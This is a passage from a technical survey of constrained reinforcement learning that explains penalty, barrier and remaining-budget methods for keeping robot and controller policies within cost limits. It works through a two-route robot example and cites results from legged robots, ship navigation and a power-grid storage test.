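*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) identifies the constraint that such methods enforce. It gives each state and action a continuation probability, which multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor, and proves that this corresponds to a chance constraint on survival. The agent must survive with at least a chosen probability until a random time determined by the discount factor. The constant added to the reward is the Lagrange multiplier of this constraint. In the robot example, requiring a survival probability of at least 0.9 gives a multiplier of 10, and at that value the two routes score equally.

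"Survival" here means avoiding the artificial termination, so its probability can be a poor measure of accumulated cost. Suppose each unit of cost multiplies the two-route robot's survival probability by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The bumpy route always costs 1, so the robot survives it with probability 0.37. The fast route also has a mean cost of 1, but its survival probability is 0.8 + 0.2e⁻⁵, or about 0.80. If a slide lasted fifty steps instead of five, the mean cost would rise to 10 but the survival probability would hardly change. This penalty is harsher on frequent small violations than on rare large ones with the same mean cost, so it is a poor fit when the large violations are the ones that injure people.

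Milosevic and colleagues therefore write that their method is not a general solver for cost budgets. They give a two-state example in which the expected cost grows without limit while the survival probability stays the same. The two measures agree when the accumulated cost follows a particular exponential distribution. The method suits limits on what happens at each moment, such as the forces in a walking body. On a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, its gait was as realistic as a specialised method's, and it reached its best result after 21 million steps instead of 90 million.

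### Choosing the weight

The designer rarely knows the largest multiplier before training, so the obvious choice is a very large penalty weight. This is harmless in theory, but in practice it magnifies estimation errors, as the P3O bound shows. Massiani and colleagues warn that it can also hinder exploration and make the numerical problem unstable, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

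Recent experiments suggest that the range of usable weights can be wide. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) used a quadratic penalty to train agents to explore as evenly as possible under a safety limit. In a small grid world, the weight ranged from 0.005 to 100. Once it was large enough to enforce the limit, raising it further barely changed the final exploration and cost. Higher weights did slow training, which took about 2,200 rounds at the lowest weight, 5,000 at a weight of 1 and 10,000 at 100.

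They also compared the penalty method with one that adjusts a multiplier. Over the last 1,000 rounds in the grid world, the penalty method either met the limit or violated it by at most 0.01 at 92.4% of checkpoints, compared with 51.0% for the multiplier method, whose policies kept swinging across the limit. On a task in which a cart swings up a pole without leaving a stretch of track, the figures were 94.5% and 53.3%. The 0.01 tolerance matters because a quadratic penalty normally leaves a small permanent excess.

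Wolf and colleagues prove that their final policy, not just the average over training, comes within any chosen error ε of both the best objective and the limit. The penalty weight must be proportional to 1/ε because the excess shrinks in inverse proportion to the weight, as it does for the two-route robot, whose excess is 4/ρ. The number of episodes required by the guarantee grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many episodes. Wolf and colleagues think this rate is too pessimistic. The proof covers only finite state spaces, so it applies to the grid world but not to the cart.

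A quadratic penalty does not need a huge weight if a multiplier supplies the permanent part of the penalty. With a multiplier of 4 and any quadratic penalty, the two-route robot scores 8 for every p up to 0.5 and less above that, so it gains nothing by exceeding the budget. CSPO also combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty, from which it derives its correction. Belouadah and colleagues propose setting α, the fraction of the excess to be removed, to the excess divided by the budget, with a maximum of 1, to avoid tuning it for each kind of task. At a cost of 30 and a budget of 25, α would be 0.2 and would shrink as the cost fell.

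The weakness of all excess penalties is that they are zero until the policy exceeds the budget. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) starts the penalty earlier by allowing each update to use only a fraction of the remaining slack, and proves that a suitable fraction reproduces a more complicated update that keeps the policy away from the limit. If the fraction were a half, the two-route robot would go from p = 0.3 to 0.4, 0.45 and 0.475, approaching the limit of 0.5 from below. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a logarithmic barrier, so the penalty rises as the policy approaches the limit.

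## Barrier functions, from 2018

A barrier, unlike an excess penalty, acts while the policy is still within its budget. It lowers the objective ever more steeply as the policy approaches the limit, so the best policy lies inside the feasible set. The idea comes from interior-point methods in classical optimisation. *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zeng and Zhang, 2018) used a logarithmic barrier in deep reinforcement learning, though not for safety. Its barrier limits how far one update can change the policy, and it gave higher final scores than ordinary proximal policy optimization (PPO) on 34 of 49 Atari games. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) applied the same kind of barrier to cost budgets.

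### The logarithmic barrier

Let R(π) again be the expected return of a policy, K(π) its expected cost and d the budget. The slack d − K(π) is the part of the expected budget that the policy leaves unused. The barrier method maximises

R(π) + (1/t) ln(d − K(π))

where t is a positive number that sets the sharpness of the barrier. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the slack shrinks to zero. With a large t, the term matters only very close to the limit.

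For the two-route robot with a budget of 0.5, the objective is 6 + 4p + (1/t) ln(0.5 − p). Its slope is 4 − 1/(t(0.5 − p)), which is zero at

p = 0.5 − 1/(4t)

| t | Best p | Expected return | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 7.8 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.4875 | 7.95 | 0.4875 |
| 100 | 0.4975 | 7.99 | 0.4975 |

The barrier's error always keeps the robot within the safety limit, whereas a quadratic penalty leaves it permanently slightly over. In exchange for staying within the limit, the robot gives up 1/t of its return.

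The same figure, 1/t, holds more generally. At the policy π that maximises the barrier objective, the barrier acts like a Lagrange multiplier of λ = 1/(t × slack), which for the robot is 4 at every t. If π also maximises the Lagrangian with this multiplier, the constrained optimum is at most R(π) + λ × slack = R(π) + 1/t. With m budgets, the return of π is at most m/t below the optimum. Liu and colleagues prove this bound for each update of their algorithm, but they assume that any policy where the gradient is zero is a global optimum. This is correct when optimising over all policies, because return is linear in the occupancy measure and the barrier is concave. Training a neural network may instead stop at a poor policy where the gradient is zero.

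A very large t is hard to use. Near the robot's best p, the slope changes at a rate of 16t, so gradient ascent settles there only if the learning rate is below 1/(8t). A larger step can jump over the barrier. For example, at t = 20 and p = 0.3, the slope is 3.75, and a learning rate of 0.1 would move p to 0.675, where the logarithm is undefined.

### Interior-point policy optimization

Interior-point policy optimization (IPO), the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, repeats three steps:

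1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the reward advantages and the average cost for each budget.
3. Take a gradient step on PPO's clipped objective plus one barrier term for each budget.

The weight IPO puts on cost depends only on the current slack, so it doesn't lag behind the policy as it does in Lagrangian training. For the two-route robot with t = 20, the weight is 0.1 at p = 0, 0.5 at p = 0.4 and 4 at p = 0.4875. With small steps and exact estimates, the robot therefore settles at p = 0.4875 without oscillating.

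Liu and colleagues compared IPO with constrained policy optimization (CPO) and a Lagrangian method on simulated robots, running each experiment ten times. In one task, the robot had to collect two apples among eight bombs, with a limit of 0.1 bombs on average. IPO achieved a higher return than CPO at a lower cost. The Lagrangian method could match IPO, but its results varied more during training, and it needed a slow search for a good starting multiplier and learning rate. IPO has only t to tune, and because both return and cost rose with t, they could find a suitable value by repeatedly halving the range.

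Liu and colleagues then raised the bomb limit to 1. Both algorithms earned almost as much as unconstrained training, but CPO finished with about 1 bomb per episode, up from about 0.8 for the untrained policy, while IPO finished with about 0.25. IPO hit fewer bombs because the logarithm has a slope everywhere inside the limit, so IPO still penalizes cost slightly when the policy is well under the limit. That small penalty is enough to make the policy avoid bombs when doing so sacrifices little reward. IPO also met both limits in a test that added mines with a separate budget.

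A later benchmark by Belouadah and colleagues is much less favourable to IPO. Its average cost exceeded the budget of 25 on eight of nine tasks, and reached 34.7 on a task where a car presses buttons. On Hopper, IPO's return was 186, compared with 1,692 for their own method, and its cost was still over budget at 27.1. In theory, IPO errs on the safe side, but only if the agent starts inside the limit and knows its exact expected cost.

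### Unsafe starts and noisy estimates

In the original apple task, the untrained policy hit about 0.8 bombs against a limit of 0.1. This made the slack negative and the barrier undefined, a case that IPO's published steps don't cover.

Noise can cause the same failure in a policy that is within its budget. Suppose the two-route robot has reached its optimum of p = 0.45 for t = 5 and estimates its mean cost from 100 trips. It slides on 9 of them on average, but about 41% of batches contain 10 or more slides. Ten slides give an estimated cost of 0.5, which leaves zero slack. The weight the barrier puts on cost is also very sensitive to chance, falling from 4 with 9 slides to 2 with 8.

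Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* that capping the barrier at a large value removes the gradient beyond the cap, so the agent gets no signal to return to safety. Better solutions either keep the agent away from the limit or change the barrier so that it works on both sides of the limit.

### Safe training with a log barrier

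Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, keep every policy inside the limit by controlling the size of each step. Their algorithm, LB-SGD, follows the gradient of the log barrier. Before each update, it calculates a cautious lower estimate of the slack and an upper estimate of how fast the next step could use it up, then shortens the step accordingly. The proof needs several assumptions:

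- The agent starts with a known policy that has slack on every budget.
- Whenever the policy is close to one or more limits, some change of its weights increases the slack on all of them at no less than a minimum rate.
- Action probabilities vary smoothly with the weights, and the policy explores enough. Common policies that choose among a fixed list of actions fail this last condition as they become deterministic.
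- The network can approximate the necessary advantages well. Any remaining error adds to the possible loss of return.

Under these assumptions, all policies during training satisfy the expected-cost constraints with high probability, although single episodes can still exceed the budget.

The number of samples needed to come within ε of the best return grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, the same rate as with the quadratic penalty of Wolf and colleagues. A comparable method that only keeps the average violation over training at zero needs about 1/ε⁴. Many of the extra samples are needed because the policy operates near the limit, where the barrier's gradient is hard to estimate. For a given accuracy and barrier, halving the slack requires 16 times as many episodes per update.

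The bound also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ) to the power 10 + 12m, where m is the number of budgets. For one budget and γ = 0.99, this factor alone is 10⁴⁴, so the bound is little help in estimating how long a real robot would have to train. In a small grid world, LB-SGD found the optimal policy while staying safe. IPO also stayed safe there, but only after Ni and Kamgarpour had tuned its step size by hand.

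### Smoothed barriers

Most neural networks start with random weights, so the designer has no safe policy to begin with. A smoothed barrier replaces the logarithm near and beyond the limit with a function that exists everywhere. Zhang and colleagues start from a version that continues as a straight line. If x is the cost minus the budget, the penalty is

−(1/μ) ln(−x), if x ≤ −1/μ²

μx + a constant, otherwise

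The constant makes the two pieces meet, and μ has the same role as t. On the straight part, each unit of cost adds a penalty of μ, so μ must be above 4 for the two-route robot. At μ = 20, a robot that starts at p = 1 faces a penalty of 20 per unit of cost and moves back towards the budget. The straight part begins only when the slack falls below 0.0025, so the best p is still 0.4875.

Zhang and colleagues changed this function because even a small slope inside the limit can make the final policy worse. In their algorithm, the penalty is zero until an action's predicted cost exceeds the budget, and its slope then rises from 1/μ to μ. It is therefore an excess penalty with a logarithmic shape, and is no longer conservative. With the value they used, μ = 2, the fast route's predicted cost of 0.5 over the robot's budget would give a penalty of only 0.35, against a gain of 4 in reward. The method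 still needs a μ that suits the scale of the rewards.

They combined this penalty with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience and rewards random behaviour. In a Safety Gym task, a version with a Lagrange multiplier learned a good policy and then got worse. Violations were rare, so the multiplier fell almost to zero and the constraint stopped affecting the agent's behaviour. The smoothed penalty has no multiplier to decay, and its performance did not decline.

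In a second test, a simulated four-legged Unitree A1 had to save energy while keeping its speed within 20% of a target. Only the smoothed penalty produced good policies at both target speeds, with the robot walking at 0.375 metres per second and galloping at 0.9. It was also the only tested method that got the real A1 to walk, although the robot accelerated less than in simulation because the simulator had modelled its rubber feet badly. A remaining weakness is that the penalty does nothing if the network underestimates the cost. In the journal version, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train two networks to predict cost and use the higher prediction.

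Another option is to continue the logarithm as a parabola, so that the price keeps rising with the violation. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025) does this for a one-legged robot that learns to flip. If z is the distance to the limit, the logarithm applies while z is at least a chosen width b. Below that, the function is

ln b − ½(((z − 2b)/b)² − 1)

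and its slope is (2b − z)/b².

The width involves a trade-off. If the two-route robot uses this function for its slack, with t = 20 and b = 0.01, its best p is still 0.4875, but the price at p = 1 is 260, which is high enough that it can make training unstable. With b = 0.05, the price at p = 1 is a manageable 12, but the curve is so gentle near the limit that the best p is 0.6, which puts the robot a fifth over its budget.

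### Barriers on legged robots

A designer can also keep the logarithm and move the limit. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking robots with a modified version of IPO. At each update, the limit is

max(d, current cost + αd)

While the robot is over budget, the temporary limit stays slightly above the robot's current cost. As the barrier pushes the cost down, the limit falls too, until it reaches the budget d.

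While the robot is over budget, the slack is always αd, so the constraint's weight stays at 1/(tαd). If tα is too large, this weight may be too small for the robot to get back under budget. Results from one of the robots, Raibo, fit this explanation.

| t | α | Unwanted body motion (limit 0.35) | Joint angles out of range (limit 0.025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.32 | 0.015 |
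| 100 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.015 |
| 1000 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.023 |

The product tα is 0.2 in the top two rows and 20 in the bottom two, and only the bottom two broke a limit. A low t can also lead to very cautious behavior. At t = 10, joint angles were out of range less than a fifth as often as the limit allowed. Kim and colleagues also trained Raibo with the exact-penalty method P3O, which finished right on both limits.

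Their robots each had 11 constraints. Five limit averages, such as the average speed at which the feet slip. The other six, which Kim and colleagues call probabilistic, limit how often something happens, such as a part of the body other than the feet touching the ground. They limit the share of time steps in which the event happens, not the probability that it happens at some point in an episode. The robot makes 100 decisions per second, so a limit of 0.025 on body contact allows contact in an average of 2.5 time steps per second.

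The same method worked in simulation for six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas, weighing from 11 to 135 kg. Only one of the three reward coefficients needed adjusting for each robot, because the limits have physical units and many come directly from the robot's specifications. Kim and colleagues then tested two of the robots outdoors. In about 25 minutes of sensor data from Raibo, the costs for joint angle, speed and torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all well below the limit of 0.025. Training took place in simulation, so violations during training did no damage.

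Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, used a barrier to make a humanoid Unitree G1 move smoothly. They limit the acceleration, speed and torque of each joint, and how fast the commands to it change, at every time step. The limits are much tighter for the arms than for the legs, which have to react to rough ground. Like CaT, their method turns violations into a probability of losing all future reward, but this probability starts to rise at 70% of the limit. If u is the fraction of the remaining 30% that the robot has used, the probability is

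p_max × (1 − (1 − u)²)

where p_max is 0.5 for the upper body and 0.25 for the lower body. For example, an arm joint with a limit of 1.5 radians per second has no penalty up to 1.05. At 1.275, the probability is already 0.375. Beyond the limit, it rises from p_max towards 1. The penalty never becomes infinite, but it is also nearly flat just below the limit, where a true logarithmic barrier is steepest.

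In simulation, upper-body commands changed at an average rate of 0.65, compared with 1.63 for CaT. Without the barrier, the rate was 0.83, so most of the gain came from other parts of the method, which include the separate limits. On the real robot, the rate was 2.5 times lower than with a policy trained on smoothness rewards.

### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions have a similar name but restrict something different. The logarithmic barrier on expected cost assesses a whole policy by its average over episodes. A control barrier function restricts how fast the agent may approach the unsafe set from its current state. It is a function h that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and each move from s to s′ must satisfy

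h(s′) ≥ (1 − k) h(s)

for a chosen k between 0 and 1. After n steps, h is at least (1 − k)ⁿ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative.

Suppose a robot is 5 metres from a wall, h is the distance and k is 0.2. The robot may move at most 1 metre closer in the next step, then 0.8 metres, then 0.64. It can get arbitrarily close to the wall but has to slow down on the way.

A limit is hard if the condition must hold for every possible outcome. Under a hard limit, the two-route robot could never take the fast route, because a slide happens there with probability 0.2 whatever the robot does. Its return would be 6. A logarithmic barrier with t = 20 gives a return of 7.95 and allows a slide on 9.75% of trips.

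Engineers often use control barrier functions as a filter between the policy and the motors. The policy proposes an action a, and the filter adds the smallest correction c that satisfies the condition. The filter needs a model of how actions change h. With several obstacles, it also has to satisfy several conditions at once. *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (2025) combines them into one function. The standard formula for this is

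h = −(1/β) ln(e^(−βh₁) + e^(−βh₂) + …)

which is always slightly below the smallest of the individual values, so a state that is safe for h is safe for all of them. For two obstacles that are both 1 metre away, β = 5 gives h = 0.86. A larger β brings h closer to 1. With a single condition, a formula can give the correction directly, which is fast enough to use throughout training.

The paper also puts the correction into the learning objective. Soft actor-critic normally trains the policy to minimise T ln π(a|s) − Q(s, a), where T is the temperature and Q the predicted return. The modified objective is

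T ln π(a|s) − Q(s, a + c)

so the policy learns from the value of the action that the robot will actually carry out. This does not necessarily make the proposals themselves safe. Near the wall, proposals to move 1.5 or 2 metres both become 1 metre and have the same Q, so the policy has no reason to prefer the more cautious one. The filter then has to stay in place after training.

A designer who wants the policy itself to respect the condition can penalise the shortfall

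max(0, (1 − k) h(s) − h(s′))

at each step. If the robot 5 metres from the wall moves 2 metres closer, it is still 3 metres away, but the condition required 4, so the shortfall is 1. The agent therefore gets a warning long before a collision, whereas a cost that counts only collisions would still be zero. The shortfall is also a cost signal like any other, and a Lagrange multiplier or a logarithmic barrier can keep its average within a budget. However, the limit is then soft again.

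## Tracking the remaining budget, from 2019

Multipliers, penalties and barriers can keep a policy's average cost within a budget, but some budgets have to hold in every episode. For example, an electric car's battery has to last on every trip. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues list such budgets as a separate form of constraint, which must hold almost surely, meaning with probability 1. To meet this constraint, an agent has to remember how much of the budget it has already used, whereas memory gives it no advantage under an expected-cost constraint.

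Suppose the two-route robot makes two trips per shift, and no shift may cost more than 5. The bumpy route is closed. The slow route returns 6 at no cost, and the fast route returns 10 but costs 5 with probability 0.2. If the robot's policy depends only on where it is and which trip it is making, it can use the fast route on at most one trip. If it had any chance of taking the fast route on both trips, it could slide twice and incur a cost of 10. The best return is therefore 16.

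A robot that tracks its remaining budget can start with the fast route. If it slides, it has no budget left and takes the slow route on the second trip. Otherwise it still has 5 left and takes the fast route again. Its expected return is 10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 19.2, and no shift costs more than 5. An expected-cost constraint with the same budget would have no effect, because two fast trips have a mean cost of 2. The robot would always take the fast route, earn a return of 20 and exceed the budget in 4% of shifts.

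Write z for the remaining budget. It starts at d, and each step subtracts the cost just incurred:

z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ)

If later costs count for less, the rule becomes zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ. For example, with γ = 0.9, a robot that spends 2 of its budget of 5 has 3.33 left, because a cost of 3.33 at the next step counts as only 3.

The next remaining budget z depends only on the current state, action and budget, so the pair (s, z) has the Markov property and standard algorithms can treat it as the state. Costs are never negative, so an overspent budget stays overspent, and checking z at the end of the episode gives the same result as checking it at every step. The yes-or-no record of past violations that Schmid and colleagues added to the state is the simplest case. The drawback is a larger state space. With 100 budget levels, a problem with 1,000 states becomes one with 100,000,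 and each additional budget multiplies the number again.

### Budgeted Markov decision processes

A budget can also be an input that the operator changes after training. Boutilier and Lu proposed this in 2016 as the budgeted Markov decision process, for finitely many states and known transition probabilities. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) extended it to continuous states and unknown dynamics. The policy takes the state and a budget β, and chooses both an action and the budget for the next step. β limits the expected future cost, so a single episode can exceed it.

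To choose an action, the agent estimates the expected return and the expected cost of each option and plots them against each other. Only the options on the upper edge of the plot matter. If β lies between the costs q₁ and q₂ of two neighbouring options on that edge, the agent takes the more costly one with probability

p = (β − q₁) / (q₂ − q₁)

For a single trip by the two-route robot, the slow route has a cost of 0 and the fast route has a cost of 1. A budget of 0.5 gives p = 0.5, the same policy as the linear programme. If the operator raises the budget to 0.8, p becomes 0.8 without retraining.

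Choosing the next budget also resolves the conflict with Bellman's principle of optimality, which arose because applying the budget of 0.5 again on the fast route would take the robot off it. In a budgeted process, the policy can assign a budget of 1 to the fast route and 0 to the slow one. The average is still 0.5, and the robot can finish either trip as planned.

Carrara and colleagues prove that the best return and cost estimates satisfy a version of the Bellman equation, in which each estimate equals the immediate reward or cost plus the discounted estimate for the next step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each application of this equation shrinks any error by a factor of γ. This fails here whenever there are at least two actions, so convergence is not guaranteed. The formula for p suggests why. Suppose the budget is 0.5. If both routes have an estimated cost of exactly 0.5, the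 robot always takes the fast route and expects a return of 10. If the estimates are 0.49 for the slow route and 0.51 for the fast one, p falls to 0.5 and the expected return falls to 8, so an error of 0.01 in cost produces an error of 2 in return.

In Carrara and colleagues' experiments on spoken dialogue and simulated driving, the estimates did converge. The researchers conjecture that this happens when return does not change too steeply with cost.

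### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, used the remaining budget to enforce a limit on every episode. The name stands for "safety augmented". Their method adds z to the state and changes the reward:

- while z is zero or more, the agent receives the normal reward;
- once z is negative, it receives −n at every step instead.

Any standard algorithm can then maximise the new reward, with no multiplier to adjust. The changes affect only the environment, so the programmer can write them as a wrapper around an existing simulator.

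If n is infinite, any policy with a finite expected return must stay within the budget with probability 1, so the best such policy is also the best policy for the original problem with a budget on every episode. A computer needs a finite n, and for that case Sootla and colleagues prove only that the best achievable value approaches the value for an infinite penalty as n grows, provided that rewards are bounded and the dynamics are reasonably smooth.

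The less likely a violation is, the larger the penalty n must be to rule it out. Suppose the two-trip robot has already slid once, and a second slide would replace that trip's return with −n. The fast route is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2n, compared with 6 for the slow one, so any n above 10 keeps the robot within its budget. If the probability of a slide were 0.001 instead of 0.2, n would have to exceed 3,990.

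However, a very large n causes trouble in training. On a task of balancing a double pendulum with a budget of 40, Sootla and colleagues normally used n = 200. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again, though the differences were small. They attribute the increase to numerical problems, because the ordinary rewards differed by at most 1 per step.

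The same task shows that an average can be misleading even when the dynamics are not random. CPO and a Lagrangian method met the budget on average by performing the task well from some starting positions and acting safely when starting from others. Some of their episodes had costs about as high as those of an unconstrained agent. The Sauté version had the best overall performance.

Removing z from the state while keeping the penalty made the policy much worse at the double-pendulum task. The policy left much of the budget unused because its input no longer included how much remained. On a single-pendulum task, removing z made little difference. Those episodes all started from nearly the same position, so the elapsed time alone was a good indicator of how much of the budget the agent had used.

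Because the budget is the starting value of z, one policy can work for several budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from a few episodes over the limit. Drawing the training budget at random between 5 and 100 made the policies more reliable.

The experimental evidence for safety with probability 1 is weaker than the theorem. On the single pendulum, Sauté versions of three standard algorithms stayed within the budget in every test episode, but 100 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation probability of almost 3%. In Safety Gym, where the state has dozens of dimensions, a few episodes went over budget. CPO and the Lagrangian method went over regularly there, though they performed the task better on average. Sauté RL also does nothing to prevent violations during training, since the agent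 has to exceed the budget to learn about the penalty.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) shows that a budget for the whole episode is equivalent to requiring, at each step, that the next action cost no more than the remaining budget. Its algorithm, MASE, estimates each action's cost with a margin of error and allows only actions whose highest plausible cost fits the remaining budget. If no action fits, for example because 0.1 is left and every action costs 0.5, MASE ends the episode with an emergency stop and penalises the action that led there. The penalty is larger when the cost estimates are more certain, because an uncertain estimate may have caused an unnecessary stop.

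If the margins of error are correct with probability 1 − δ, MASE stays within the budget throughout training with at least that probability. In two Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 20, it did so in every episode, while Sauté RL exceeded the budget in some. MASE's final return was lower than the other methods', probably because emergency stops limited its exploration. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can always stop and return safely to the start, which a delivery robot in a corridor may be able to do but a car on a motorway cannot.

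### Learning from recorded data

When an agent cannot safely experiment, it has to learn from records of what others did. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use a budget variable for this case. They first estimate Q(s, a), the lowest expected future cost after taking action a in state s, and V(s), the lowest expected future cost from s. Both ignore the reward. With a remaining budget of z, the agent may take only actions with Q(s, a) ≤ z.

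Subtracting actual costs from z works when the dynamics are deterministic, but not when they are random. Suppose the two-route robot starts a single trip with a budget of 1 on expected cost. The fast route has an expected cost of exactly 1, so the robot may take it. If it then slides, it faces five unsafe steps with a budget of 1, and no action is allowed. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the budget by a different rule:

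z′ = V(s′) + (z − Q(s, a)) / γ

The agent receives whatever the new state s′ requires, plus any slack it had before. With γ = 1, the robot's budget becomes 5 if it slides and 0 if it does not, which averages 0.2 × 5 = 1. In general, Q(s, a) equals the immediate cost c plus γ times the average of V(s′), so

c + γE[z′] = c + γE[V(s′)] + z − Q(s, a) = z

The current budget always covers the immediate cost plus the average next budget, so every policy that takes only allowed actions meets the limit on expected cost. Individual episodes can still exceed the limit, because the budget increases after an unlucky outcome.

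The rule can also be too strict. With a budget of 0.5, the fast route's expected cost of 1 is too high, so the robot must always take the slow route, for a return of 6. Carrara and colleagues' method would mix the routes, for a return of 8. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their rule may exclude some feasible policies when outcomes are random. In a small grid world, they found that its return was only slightly below the exact optimum, and the gap disappeared as the dynamics became less random.

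BCRL trains a policy by attaching a random budget of at least Q(s, a) to each recorded step, calculating the next budget, and running a standard algorithm for learning from fixed data. It kept the average cost within the budget on all 38 simulated tasks in a benchmark. On 16 of them, it had the highest return among the methods that met the budget. Costs varied widely between individual tests. On one button-pressing task, the cost was 0.79 ± 2.10 times the budget, so some tests must have gone far over.

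BCRL also learned to steer ships through the Singapore Strait from about two years of recorded voyages. Coming within 555 metres of another vessel had a cost of 1. The table compares BCRL with three other methods that adapt to different budgets, using the most congested fifth of the scenarios.

| Navigator | Rate of close encounters | Reached the destination | Average distance from the captain's course |
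|---|---|---|---|
| Human captains | 30% | 100% | 0 m |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 52 m |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 87 m |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 252 m |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 371 m |

BCRL had more close encounters than the other three learned policies, but it was also the most likely to complete the voyage. The methods with far fewer encounters mostly failed to complete it.

### A recursion for the violation probability

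Under a chance constraint on total cost, the violation probability has no Bellman equation in terms of the state alone. Lu and Yi obtain one by adding the remaining budget to the state.

Let q(s, b, h) be the probability that the episode ends over budget if the agent is in state s at step h with b units left. At the final step H, q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise. For earlier steps,

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b − w, h + 1)

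where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, a is the action that the policy takes with b units left, and w is the cost of that action in units. The calculation works backwards from the last step, as in ordinary dynamic programming. For the two-trip robot with a budget of 5, it gives:

| Trip | Budget left | Route | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 5 | Fast | 0 |
| Second | 0 | Fast | 0.2 |
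| Second | 0 | Slow | 0 |
| First | 5 | Fast, then always fast | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| First | 5 | Fast, then slow after a slide | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0 |

Once the state includes the remaining budget, the designer can turn the chance constraint into an expected-cost constraint, as Geibel and Wysotzki did, by assigning a new cost of 1 to each episode that ends over budget. The linear programme for CMDPs then applies to the larger state space. With δ = 0.02, for example, the robot can take the fast route with probability 0.5 after a slide, which gives a return of 19.6. The best return without randomisation is 19.2.

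An exact calculation would need a separate table entry for every possible remaining budget, and in a task without an end it would never finish. Lu and Yi make the table finite by rounding in ways that only make the limit stricter. They choose a step H late enough that the discounted cost after it is at most a small allowance, and subtract this allowance from the budget. They then divide the rest into equal units, round the number of units down, and round the cost of every step up. Any episode that meets the stricter limit also meets the original one.

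In the power-grid experiment, the budget is 0.30, the discount factor is 0.85 and each step costs at most 1. An allowance of 0.005 gives H = 48, and units of 0.0015 give a starting budget of 196 units. Rounding up 48 costs can add almost 0.072 to the total. In the worst case, the test therefore rejects an episode with a true cost of only about 0.223. A policy whose costs often fall just below the limit may fail the test even though it is safe.

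### How many samples a chance constraint needs

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent has to estimate them. Lu and Yi assume a simulator that can draw a next state for any chosen state and action. They use the samples for each state-action pair to form a set of plausible transition probabilities. At every step of the recursion, they use the member of this set that gives the highest violation probability. This produces an upper bound on the true violation probability, which they call a Bellman distributional certificate. With high probability, the bound holds for all policies at once. Testing each policy separately would take far more computation, since the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

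Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, ε the acceptable loss of return and ρ a safety margin. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is

SA × [1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1 / ((1 − γ)ρ²)]

With that many samples, the learned policy satisfies the chance constraint. Its return is within ε of the return of the best policy whose violation probability, after rounding, is at most δ − ρ. The previous best sample bound for deterministic policies grew with S² and 1/(1 − γ)⁴.

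Lu and Yi also prove that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. For the safety term, they construct problems in which each state has one safe action and every other action is slightly more likely to fail. Actions fail with probability roughly 1 − γ at each step, and the safe action's failure probability is lower by roughly ρ(1 − γ). To detect this difference, a learner needs about (1 − γ) / (ρ(1 − γ))² samples per action, which is the second term of the formula.

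The first term is the same as for a problem with no constraint. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.5 (out of a possible return of 100) and ρ = 0.005, both terms are about 4 million samples per pair. A chance constraint therefore need not require many more samples than the reward does. It does require many more when the designer wants to use nearly all of the tolerated violation probability, because ρ must then be small, and halving ρ quadruples the second term.

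These results assume a fixed bound on the number of possible next states after any action. They also assume a planning oracle, a procedure that finds the best policy among those that pass the test. The theorem covers how many samples the oracle needs as input, but not how long it runs.

### The storage test

Lu and Yi tested the method on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard model of a small power grid, with a battery at one of its 14 connection points. Each of the 176 states combines the battery's charge, the time of day and the demand for power. At each step, the controller charges the battery, discharges it or leaves it idle. The reward measures operating benefit, and the cost measures how badly the power lines are overloaded. The probability that the total discounted cost exceeds 0.30 must be at most 0.15.

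For comparison, they also used the expected-cost limit from Markov's inequality, 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045. The table shows the best possible returns when the transition probabilities are known.

| Constraint | Policies allowed | Best return |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | Deterministic | 4.46376 |
| Expected cost at most 0.045 | Random choice of policy at the start | 4.45525 |
| Expected cost at most 0.045 | Deterministic | 4.45213 |

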